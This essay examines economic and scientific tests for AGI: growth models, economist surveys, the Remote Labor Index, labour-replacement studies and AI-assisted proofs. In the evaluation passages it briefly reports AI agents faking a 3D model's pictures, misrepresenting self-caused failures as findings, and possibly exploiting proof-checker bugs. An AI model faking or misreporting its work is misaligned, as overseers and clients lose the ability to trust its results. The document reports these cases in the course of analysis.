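Suppose instead that AI makes half the economy, measured by cost, infinitely productive and leaves the other half exactly as it was. The first half might be software, accounting and design, and the second half nursing, building and restaurant work. How much this raises output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people replace one kind of product with another when relative prices change. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 1% fall in the relative price of design raises the amount of design people buy, relative to nursing, by only about 0.5%. The two halves are poor substitutes, and economists would write total output as:

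Y = 1 / (½/X₁ + ½/X₂)

X₁ and X₂ are the amounts the two halves produce, and both start at 1. As X₁ goes to infinity, ½/X₁ goes to zero and output rises from 1 to 2, so infinite productivity in half the economy only doubles total output. Spread over 20 years, that doubling adds about 3.5% a year to the growth that would have happened anyway. A tenfold increase in X₁ would raise output to 1.82, so further improvements to the automated half would add little.

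The calculation assumes that no workers move from the automated half to the other half. If all the accountants and designers could become equally good nurses and builders, X₂ would also double and total output would quadruple. The table shows both cases, and the results when AI automates a larger share of the economy.

| Share of the economy automated | Output if nobody moves | Growth per year over 20 years | Output if everyone moves | Growth per year over 20 years |
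|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | ×2 | 3.5% | ×4 | 7.2% |
| 90% | ×10 | 12.2% | ×100 | 25.9% |
| 99% | ×100 | 25.9% | ×10,000 | 58.5% |

Automating half the economy over 20 years would not produce 10% growth by itself, even with perfect retraining. A tenfold acceleration would require AI to automate roughly 90% of the economy if workers moved freely, and nearly all of it if they did not. Economists who agree about the mathematics can therefore make very different forecasts, because they disagree about how much of the economy AI will leave untouched and how easily people can do without that part.

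A growth threshold also needs a minimum duration. If the same doubling of output took five years instead of 20, growth would average 15% a year before returning to normal, and the economy would pass Nadella's test with the same technology.

Cunningham responds to the bottleneck argument by saying that if people remain a bottleneck, machines cannot yet do everything people can do, so AGI has not arrived. This is correct under his definition. But the definition used here covers only intellectual tasks, so a system could meet it and still be unable to lift a patient or repair a roof. AGI in this sense could easily coexist with a severe bottleneck.

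Even under Cunningham's definition, people's preferences could create a bottleneck, since some might want a human teacher or therapist even if a machine were equally good. Cunningham answers that output of every other good would still double each year. That may be true, but GDP wouldn't necessarily double. If people spent most of their money on human services, the official growth rate would mostly reflect how fast the supply of those services was growing, even though the economy would be producing vast quantities of almost everything else and buyers would be paying very little for it.

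### What economists expect

In early 2026, few economists expected explosive growth. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed five groups about the American economy: 69 economists, 27 people who worked at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average.

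The respondents considered three scenarios for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI is an effective collaborator. It can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and self-driving taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can do years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

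The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely it is used, and a capability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

Without assuming any scenario, the median economist expected American growth to average 2.5% a year in the late 2040s, close to the recent rate. In the rapid scenario, the median forecasts for the same period were higher:

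| Group | Annual growth, 2045–2049 | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |
| AI experts (industry and policy) | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |

Growth of 3.5% would still make a large difference over time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, says that the American economy would be worth $54.7 trillion in 2050 instead of $43.7 trillion. But the United States grew faster between 1951 and 1973, averaging about 4% a year. The economists noted that earlier technologies such as electricity took decades to raise productivity, and they expected shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and political conflict to hold growth back. Some doubted that a developed country could sustain double-digit growth, because none has.

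The rapid scenario describes AI that would meet most definitions of AGI, but no group's median forecast came near Nadella's 10%, let alone Cotra's 20–30%. If these forecasts are right, a tenfold threshold might never be met even with very capable AI, and using it to test for AGI would give a false negative. The forecasts are for one country while the thresholds are for the world, but the gap between forecasts and thresholds is too wide for this to matter much.

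These forecasts rest on answers from 121 of the 4,866 experts Karger and colleagues contacted. They acknowledge that the survey displayed historical data prominently, which may have made respondents reluctant to forecast anything unprecedented. Cunningham finds the results hard to believe because the rapid scenario is close to his definition of AGI and allows another 20 years of progress after 2030. Some people explained the modest medians by saying that AGI might either raise or lower GDP. Cunningham replies that the pessimistic forecasts should then be lower in the rapid scenario, but they are higher.

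Other published estimates vary even more. Karger and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu's calculation that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points to annual total factor productivity growth in the near term. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about one half if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour.

#### Do economists disagree about AI or about economics?

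Cunningham argued in 2025 that people's growth forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing up the variance, a measure of spread, in the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030:

| Source of the variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
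| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Disagreement about the economic effects of AI was around 50 times as large as disagreement about its progress. The results for 2050 were similar. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about economics, though they note that respondents may have imagined different capabilities when reading the same scenario.

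The result depends heavily on the economists' shared belief that AI will have a modest effect. Suppose one economist gives the rapid scenario a probability of 7% and another gives it 20%. If they agree that rapid progress would add one percentage point to growth, their overall forecasts will differ by only 0.13 points. If they agree that it would add 25 points, their forecasts will differ by more than three points, and their disagreement about AI will matter a great deal. The survey shows what economists with conventional expectations disagree about, without testing whether those expectations are right.

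Even if everyone agreed that the rapid scenario had happened, economists would still disagree about how much growth to expect from it. An observer who sees 4% growth therefore can't infer from it how capable the AI is.

### What GDP misses

Growth statistics could also miss much of what AI produces. Statisticians calculate real growth by dividing spending by a price index, which is meant to remove the effect of changing prices. That effect is difficult to isolate when a new product replaces an old one.

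Suppose the residents of a city buy 1,000 wills a year from lawyers at $500 each. An AI service then offers equally good wills for $5, and the residents buy 2,000 a year from it instead. Spending on wills falls from $500,000 to $10,000. The measured change in output depends on how statisticians classify these same 2,000 wills. If they treat the AI's wills and the lawyers' wills as the same product, they will find that the price has fallen by 99% and real output has doubled. If they treat them as different products, they may record the loss of $500,000 of lawyers' work and only $10,000 of new output, a fall of 98%.

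Quality improvements cause a similar problem. If a $20 monthly subscription gives access to a much better model this year than last year, its quality-adjusted price has fallen, and that is the price that matters for real output. But statisticians have to decide how much it has fallen, which is hard because they have to judge how many of last year's answers one of this year's is worth.

Free services are even harder to capture, because GDP mostly counts things people pay for. If someone gets good advice from a free chatbot and cancels a $100 appointment, GDP falls by $100 unless the person spends the money on something else. GDP has always left out unpaid work such as raising one's own children, but AI could greatly increase the valuable work that nobody pays for. Some of the respondents who expected the fastest growth told the Forecasting Research Institute that American GDP might no longer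 be a relevant measure in a radically changed world.

These problems make a false negative more likely. They could hardly hide growth of 30% a year, but they might account for the difference between 3% and 5%, the range where most economists expect the effect to fall.

### Growth from building data centres

Spending on AI can also raise GDP before AI does any useful work. When a company builds a data centre, statisticians count the spending as investment, which is part of GDP. That spending adds to GDP even if the company never switches on the computers.

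Imports reduce this effect. They are subtracted when GDP is calculated because they were made elsewhere (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on foreign chips, investment rises by $10 billion but GDP rises by only $4 billion.

Data centre construction adds to growth only when companies spend more on it than they did the year before. If they spend less, it reduces growth. Growth could therefore slow just as the completed data centres started doing useful work.

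The American figures for the third quarter of 2026 show how hard it is to separate these effects. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3%, up from 2.2% in the second quarter (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). The government had first estimated 3.4%, and raised this partly because of stronger business investment driven by AI construction and software. An annual rate of 4.3% means that the economy grew by about 1% in three months. Quarterly rates vary a lot, and growth had been only 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025.

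In the first estimate, business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7%, the fastest since 2020, and investment in computers and related equipment grew by 37.4%, according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026). But imports of chips and other AI-related goods also surged, and investment in housing fell as data centres drew resources away from home building.

In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) attributes almost all of the growth in investment to AI. He also attributes much of the growth in consumer spending to AI, because rising share prices have made shareholders richer and more willing to spend. If he is right, expectations about AI are raising GDP, and would do so for a while even if they turned out to be wrong. Baker adds that computer prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1%, after long tending to fall.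 A price index that missed this increase would have overstated the growth in investment.

### Has AI raised productivity?

Productivity is a better guide than GDP to whether AI is doing useful work, but it can also rise quickly for other reasons. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, as output grew by 4.9% and hours worked did not change. This was the fastest rise since the third quarter of 2020, when businesses were reopening after the first pandemic lockdowns and generative AI played no part in the increase.

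The longer-term figures are less dramatic. Productivity rose by 2.4% over the year to the third quarter of 2026 and has grown by an average of 2.3% a year since late 2019. That is clearly above the 1.5% average of the previous business cycle, but close to the 2.2% average since 1947.

Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on aggregate productivity appeared small so far and that the recent improvement probably had causes that predated the spread of generative AI. Most firms were not using AI intensively, or at all. They did most of their analysis in June, so it doesn't cover the strong third quarter. The International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) reports Federal Reserve research that attributes much of the improvement in output per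 hour to increased investment and heavier use of equipment and labour.

The evidence of an effect is better in the information sector, which includes software and publishing. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows that since generative AI appeared, productivity there has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the economy as a whole. One would expect AI's effects to appear in this sector first, since programmers adopted it early. However, the sector includes companies that *sell* AI, and Carollo and colleagues found that the firms producing AI models already account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. A company that sells billions of dollars' worth of AI subscriptions with a few thousand employees raises the sector's output per hour even if its customers gain nothing from the product.

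Faster growth would show that AI was doing a large share of the economy's work only if productivity rose quickly in industries that use AI but don't sell it, and kept rising after the construction boom ended. Manufacturing showed no such rise in the third quarter of 2026, when its output per hour was 0.1% lower than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

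## Would the replacement of human workers show it?

Output per hour does not show whether people or machines did the work. Other proposals therefore measure how much of people's paid work machines can take over. A job is in some ways a better test than an exam, because it includes whatever the employer turns out to need. But jobs disappear, change and pay differently once machines can do them, so it is hard to measure what share of all work machines can do.

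### Tests based on jobs

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, suggested in 2005 replacing Turing's game with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs would have to be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do. As Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* explains, he proposed measuring progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. He hoped general-purpose systems would learn the jobs as people do, so that engineers would not have to build a separate machine for each.

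The sample jobs in Nilsson's lecture slides include financial examiner, receptionist, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) describes the employment test as more demanding than having a robot earn a university degree. The test is also stricter than the definition of AGI used here, because it includes physical jobs.

OpenAI's phrase "most economically valuable work" can serve as a labour criterion too, once somebody decides how to measure "most". Suppose a town employs 60 clerks at $40,000 a year and 40 doctors at $160,000, and an AI system can do all of the clerks' work and none of the doctors'. The system can do 60% of the jobs but only 27% of the work as measured by wages. OpenAI's definition also leaves open whether "outperform" means better, faster or cheaper. In early 2026, Ajeya Cotra described in her newsletter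 Planned Obsolescence a dispute over whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 already met the definition. The policy writer Dean Ball thought it did, but Cotra disagreed, partly because the model could not manage a profitable vending machine.

In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) defined transformative AI as AI that transforms society by replacing people in at least 50% of economically useful work. In 2018 they asked people attending three AI conferences when AI would be able to do various shares of the tasks that people were then paid to do. They asked about tasks rather than jobs because a system might do half of a lawyer's tasks without replacing the lawyer. The median respondent estimated that AI could already do 21.5% of the tasks and would be able to do 60% by 2028.

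Their survey question differs from their definition because it concerns what AI could feasibly do, not whom it has replaced. It also counts each kind of task once, however many people do it, so tuning church organs counts as much as processing invoices. Many narrow systems together could also meet the definition.

Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the "economic Turing test", in which an employer makes the judgement. He described the test, which he said he had not invented, in an interview transcribed as *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025). An employer takes on an agent for a particular job for one to three months. If the employer then decides to hire the agent, and it turns out to be a machine, the machine has passed for that role. Mann would apply the test to a basket of jobs, weighted by the money people earn from each, much as statisticians measure inflation with a basket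 of goods. He would say transformative AI had arrived when machines passed for about 50% of the basket, though he does not think the exact figure matters much. Lenny's Newsletter, which published the interview, gives his likely date as 2027 or 2028.

A trial of this length would reveal problems that an exam could miss, such as forgetting last month's instructions, and the employer has a reason to judge carefully. But passing shows only that machines could replace workers. Mann expects institutions to change slowly, so machines could pass the test for half of all jobs while people were still doing most of them. Nobody has run the test on a representative basket of jobs, and that would require thousands of employers who did not know whether they were supervising a person.

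### Automated work loses its value

Togelius (2024) objects in *On the "economic definition" of AGI* that if a technology outperformed people at most economically valuable work, that work would stop being so valuable, and people would find other things to do. He points out that nobody a thousand years ago could have imagined an economy in which very few people farmed and many were management consultants or software developers.

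Consider a simplified country where farming accounts for 60% of the value of all work. Engineers then invent machines that can do all the farming and nothing else. Food becomes cheap, and the farmers move to other jobs, some of them new.

| Kind of work | Share of value before the machines | Share of value afterwards | Can machines do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 60% | 5% | Yes |
| Building, crafts and trade | 40% | 35% | No |
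| New kinds of work | 0% | 60% | No |

With a fixed basket based on the first year, machines can do 60% of the work, which is above Mann's threshold. With a current basket, they can do only 5%. The machines are equally capable in both calculations, so the verdict depends only on which year's values the observer uses.

For farm machinery, the current basket gives a more sensible measure of intelligence, since a combine harvester is not AGI and a fixed basket risks a false positive from such narrow machines. But a current basket can badly underrate a general system. Suppose an AI system can do all office work for almost nothing but cannot do anything physical. Office work might fall to 5% of the value of all work, as farming did, while nurses and builders earned most of the country's income. The system would then score only 5%, a false negative, although it could match people at every intellectual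 task.

Togelius thinks it preposterous that any technology could outperform people at work they invented in response to it. He also notes that a language model would have been of little use in the distant past, when most people milked cows and harvested wheat, so the economic definition of AGI is relative to a time and a culture. He concludes that AGI is a useless concept, but that doesn't follow. Inflation also depends on the choice of a basket of goods, and statisticians still measure it usefully by publishing the basket and updating it.

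*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that people will always have new work to move to. The electronic calculator replaced people who did arithmetic for a living, but it could not do their next jobs because it lacked their general abilities. Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI able to do all of today's remote work, without having been tailored to it, would probably have many of those abilities and could learn the new jobs too.

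Examiners could test this disagreement by choosing a fixed set of jobs, waiting until a system can do nearly all of them, and then trying the system on kinds of work that appeared after its developers finished it. If its score fell from 90% to 20%, Togelius's historical pattern would be continuing. If the score stayed near 90%, people would no longer be escaping automation by changing jobs, and the result would be much better evidence of generality than any score on the original set.

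### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika and colleagues, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, built their Remote Labor Index from freelance work that people had already done. It contains 240 projects in fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. Most came from freelancers on the platform Upwork, who sold the researchers samples of their past work. Each project includes a written brief, the files needed to do the job, and a human professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the largest took more than 100 hours and cost more than $10,000. The researchers keep 230 projects private so that developers cannot train their systems on them.

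An AI agent receives the brief and the files and has to produce the finished work. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide, by majority vote, whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The three judge by overall impression because work can satisfy every item on a checklist and still look amateurish, especially in design.

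In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had a rate of 1.7%. In some failures, agents delivered corrupt files, drew childish pictures out of basic shapes, or made an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. They succeeded mostly at editing audio, generating images, writing reports and coding interactive charts. Manus did even worse by dollar value because it succeeded on the cheaper projects. The ones it completed were worth $1,720 out of a total of $143,991, or 1.2%.

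The judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but two judges who each accepted 2.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time, because they would both reject nearly everything. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work improves, and they suggest using more experienced judges and giving them more time.

The rate rose quickly in 2026. In a mid-year update, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a rate of 15.8%, up from a previous record of 4.17%. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, and other early reports gave 16.1%. Some of the improvement came from the setup. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, agents had up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs. A second agent also criticised the work as a demanding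 client would, so that the first could revise it.

In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice that of Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best rate had risen more than sixteenfold in 13 months. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that this result alone established that the model could do tasks previously impossible for AI.

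A score on the index tells us more than an ordinary test result, because real clients wanted the work and paid for it, and the professionals' prices show how much it was worth. The score doesn't show an economic effect, though. The clients already had their finished work before any agent tried the project, so nobody bought the agent's version and no freelancer lost a commission. The agent also never had to find a client, ask what a vague brief meant or deal with a client who changed their mind. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that involves talking to clients, such as tutoring, and work in teams, such as project management. They acknowledge that an AI could score 100% and still be worse than people at the kinds of work they left out.

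### From acceptable work to replaced workers

Clients usually do not know in advance which projects the AI will do well, and they have to check the results, so an automation rate of 41.3% does not mean that they will stop hiring 41.3% of freelancers.

Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for a project, and the client can try an AI first and hire the freelancer only if the AI fails. If the AI succeeds with probability p, trying it first saves money on average only if running it and checking its work together cost less than p × $200, the expected saving on the freelancer's fee. This assumes that the client notices every failure and does not mind the delay.

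| Date | Best system | Automation rate | Most the client should spend on running and checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | $5 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $32 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | $83 |

In October 2025, checking the AI's work would not have been worth even ten minutes of a manager's time. By November 2026, trying the AI first could be worthwhile, depending on how much it cost to run it and check its work. The effect on employment could therefore stay close to zero for a long time and then grow quickly, even if the technology improved steadily.

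The cost of running the systems still mattered in mid-2026. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update, says that the testers capped spending per project at $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for other models. A run that used the full $150 would have been poor value for a $200 project.

Checking is also difficult to automate. 新智元 reports that when the Center for AI Safety tried using AI judges instead of people, the AI judges overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of its model. A judge could discover this only by opening the model and inspecting its geometry, which requires many of the skills the agent lacked.

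Regular jobs may be harder to automate than separate projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on the regular work of staff at the research organisation Epoch AI, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch would apply to an employee. But a manager would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying.

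Epoch removed basic chart-making from the evaluation and partly automated it in daily work because Fable 5.1 had become good enough at it. The staff still had plenty of other work. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two newest, and none met the standard for an employee. So the model that completed 41.3% of freelance projects could not yet take over the work of one small organisation.

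AI can also do most of the work in a field without replacing anybody, if the amount of work grows. Mann said in 2025 that Claude was writing about 95% of Anthropic's software engineering code, but that the company was producing 10 or 20 times as much code as before. If it was 20 times as much, people were still writing as much code as they had before AI. Anthropic was also still hiring aggressively. An observer who judged by AI's share of the code would have concluded that it had replaced nearly all programmers, even though the payroll showed no replacement.

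### Has AI reduced employment?

If AI is replacing people, employment should fall first in the occupations where AI can do most of the work. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen looked for this in 2025. As Karger and colleagues summarise the results, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to other workers after generative AI came into wide use, while older workers saw little effect. If employment in the comparison group had grown by 5%, for example, employment in the exposed group would have fallen by about 9%.

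The first effects could plausibly appear among young workers. Employers often give beginners well-defined tasks that need little knowledge of the organisation, which are also the tasks AI does best. But the period after 2022 differed from earlier years in other ways too. Interest rates had risen sharply, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard tested the AI explanation with Danish data. They found a similar decline among young workers, but it was not strongly linked to whether firms had adopted generative AI. If firms were replacing beginners with AI, the decline should have been greater at the firms that used it. This is good evidence against the simplest account, though not against every role for AI. A firm might stop hiring trainees because it *expects* AI to do their work soon. A translation agency that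 uses no AI might also cut jobs after losing customers to one that does.

Two other studies cited by Karger and colleagues found no sign of a general upheaval. Gimbel and colleagues (2025) found that the mix of occupations was broadly stable. Davis (2026) found that employment in highly exposed sectors had grown more slowly than in the rest of the economy since late 2022, but that wages there had not fallen. A large fall in demand for workers would probably push wages down eventually, although wages usually respond more slowly than hiring.

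AI at the time was also probably not capable enough to replace workers on a large scale. When Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen published their results, the best agent could complete only a few percent of freelance projects by itself. AI might still have reduced hiring by helping experienced workers do tasks they used to delegate to beginners, but this would not show that any system could do a whole job.

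A fall in hiring is also harder to attribute than layoffs are, because a company may give a reason for dismissing 100 people but doesn't have to explain why it never advertised a job.

Employment in any one country can also mislead observers about the state of AI, because companies can move work such as customer service from the United States to cheaper countries such as the Philippines. Observers in the United States might mistake this offshoring for automation, while those in the Philippines might see job growth and miss automation elsewhere.

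National statistics on labour force participation would probably be slow to show an effect. Experts in Karger and colleagues' survey expected the American rate to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050 even in the rapid scenario, and they expected AI to cause only about half of the fall.

### Labour's share of income

Labour's share of income covers whatever work people are doing at the time, so using it doesn't require choosing a basket of jobs. If machines took over most work and people found little else to do, the share should fall sharply. Karger and colleagues cite a model by the economist Anton Korinek of an economy after AGI, in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year and wages collapse unless governments redistribute income. They also cite Daron Acemoglu, who expects much smaller productivity gains but still considers a falling labour share the most plausible outcome. A falling share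 could therefore result from either AGI or fairly modest AI. It could also result from companies gaining the power to charge higher prices.

Labour's share of income could even rise when machines take over a large part of the economy. In the earlier example of an economy with two halves that are poor substitutes for each other, the price of the automated half's products falls faster than the quantity people buy rises. As automation becomes nearly free, people spend almost all their money on the other half. If that half consists mainly of human services such as nursing, most of the country's income goes to workers. Labour's share therefore works well as a sign of AGI only when machines can do almost everything, including the physical work that would otherwise become the bottleneck.

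### Jobs that machines could do but people keep

Some people will keep their jobs after machines can do them, because the law requires a person or because customers want one. Karger and colleagues told their survey respondents to bear in mind that regulation and social norms could delay the use of AI that was already capable.

A legal requirement can make employment figures misleading about who does the work. Suppose the law requires a radiologist to sign every X-ray report. A hospital with ten radiologists buys an AI system that writes all the reports accurately, and the radiologists spend their days reading and signing them. Employment has not changed, although the machine now does the work. If the law later allows a radiologist to sign a hundred reports at once, the hospital may need only one radiologist, and employment would then fall by 90% with no change in the technology.

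An observer can partly correct for this by recording what people do at work as well as how many are employed. If the radiologists rarely change a report, and patients fare worse when they do, the law probably keeps them employed. If they often catch serious errors, the hospital still needs them.

Preferences for human workers raise a harder problem. Computers have played chess better than any person since the 1990s, but spectators still pay to watch people play because they want a contest between human beings, which no machine can provide however well it plays. A criterion that required machines to take over every job could never be met while such jobs existed. Leaving these jobs out of the basket would solve only part of the problem, because many other jobs depend partly on such preferences. A parent may choose a human teacher because children learn more from one, which is a fact about what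 machines can do, or simply because the parent likes the idea. Mann's test can separate these reasons when the work happens online and the customer does not know which teacher is the machine, but it cannot separate them in a classroom.

People may also preserve work for the sake of the workers. Karger and colleagues cite an argument by Korinek and Juelfs that a government trying to maximise welfare would phase out work gradually, beginning with people who produce little and gain little from their jobs apart from the pay. In a country that followed this advice, high employment would be a result of the policy rather than evidence that machines could not do the work.

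### Could AI carry on without people?

Cotra has proposed "a completely self-sufficient AI population" as a milestone. This means AI systems, with the machines and infrastructure they need, that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The milestone does not depend on wages, licensing laws or customers' tastes. In early 2026 she thought it might happen within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

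To survive, the systems would have to repair power stations and data centres. To grow, they would eventually have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and then chips, and build new sources of power, using robots for all the physical work. They would also have to find substitutes when materials ran short and invent new technologies. A collection of narrow machines could follow a fixed routine for a while, but it would probably fail at the first serious problem its designers had not foreseen. Self-sufficiency would therefore be much stronger evidence of general ability than replacing half of today's workers.

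It could also come long after AGI in the sense used here. A system might match people at every intellectual task while the world had far too few robots to run a mine. Cotra accepts that her milestone depends on deployment as well as capability. If people still built and maintained all the power stations and then died, a very capable AI population might not be able to take over their work in time. She considers this dependence on deployment an advantage, because she expects AI companies and chip manufacturers to automate their own operations within a couple of years of being able to. These firms are used to new technology and have a strong incentive to work faster and more cheaply.

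The milestone concerns machines actually in place, but nobody can observe it directly because that would require everyone to die. The closest safe experiment would be to keep people out of an entire supply chain, from the mine to the data centre, for several years and see whether production continued. Companies are unlikely to do this while keeping a few technicians costs little and protects against failures.

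Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AI does most of the research, robots are common and people still do occasional tasks throughout the supply chain. If a chip factory's last ten technicians repair a machine once a month, the payroll shows that the factory has replaced nearly all its workers, but not whether it could run without the remaining ten.

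## Would scientific discoveries show it?

No licensing law limits discovery to people, and a proof is valid even if people would have preferred a human to find it. A discovery is also new, so a machine cannot have copied it from an answer key. Several people have therefore proposed scientific discovery as the sign of advanced AI, though they disagree about what a machine would have to discover.

### The proposed tests

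The systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano chose the Nobel Prize as his standard. *Artificial intelligence to win the Nobel Prize and beyond* (Kitano, 2016) called for an AI system that could make prizeworthy discoveries in biomedicine. *Nobel Turing Challenge* (Kitano, 2021) extended this to science in general, with a deadline of 2050. The prize is only a symbol. Kitano wants a machine that produces a continuous flow of discoveries with a high degree of autonomy. It must also choose which topics are worth studying, publish its results and explain why they matter. He would consider the challenge met in practice once the Nobel committee had to worry whether a candidate was a person or a machine.

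These extra conditions are needed because a narrow system can already contribute to a Nobel Prize. In 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the chemistry prize for AlphaFold, which does little besides predict the shapes of proteins. People chose the problem, built the system for it and wrote the papers.

Hassabis has proposed a stricter test. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he would train an AI system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could find general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. If it could, he says, "that would be AGI". According to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he wants machines to come up with groundbreaking conjectures of their own and does not think solving an equation or proving a conjecture is enough.

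An examiner could recognise success in this "Einstein test" fairly easily. Astronomers discovered in 1859 that Mercury's orbit rotates slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, and general relativity accounts for the difference of 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) per century. If the machine's equations gave the same figure, luck would be an unlikely explanation.

Running the test fairly would be harder. By 1911 Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and had argued that gravity bends light, so the training texts would include part of his reasoning. An earlier cutoff would remove these hints but leave even less training data, and the model might fail for that reason alone. The examiners also know the answer, and could give it away by asking a question about curved space. Kitano avoids this problem by asking for new discoveries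 instead of old ones.

Holden Karnofsky uses the term PASTA, or "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", for AI that can do essentially everything people now do to speed up science and technology, including reading papers, choosing problems, running experiments and judging the results. His proposal does not depend on any particular discovery. PASTA could be one system or many, so the world could have it without any single system being AGI.

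All three standards are much higher than the definition of AGI used here. Almost everyone would fail the Einstein test, so a system could match people across most intellectual tasks and still fail it. A lack of discoveries is therefore weak evidence against AGI. Whether discoveries are strong evidence for AGI became a practical question in 2026.

### Three results from 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that it places all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, on a single line. This gives the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. A standard formula estimates that there are 78,628 primes below one million. The actual number is 78,498, so the estimate is off by 130. If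 the hypothesis is true, the error for numbers up to x is less than √x × ln(x) / (8π) whenever x is at least 2,657. When x is one million, that limit is about 550.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. He did not publish a paper. The proof consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later its users had verified it, as the Lean and Mathlib communities explained in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They made four checks:

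- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, where experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people tried it.
- The code proves that statement and not some easier one. Two independent programs compared them.
- The proof is valid. Several separately written checkers accepted it.

The last check needed several programs because a checker might have a bug. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and people worried an AI might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. He had not seen any AI do this unless somebody asked it to. He had just written a checker with a formal proof of its reliability, and the community used it on Alpöge's code.

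In October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the limits of computing. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis was that, for some fixed number c above zero, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. The refutation gives a method whose exponent, as a fraction of n, shrinks toward zero as n grows.

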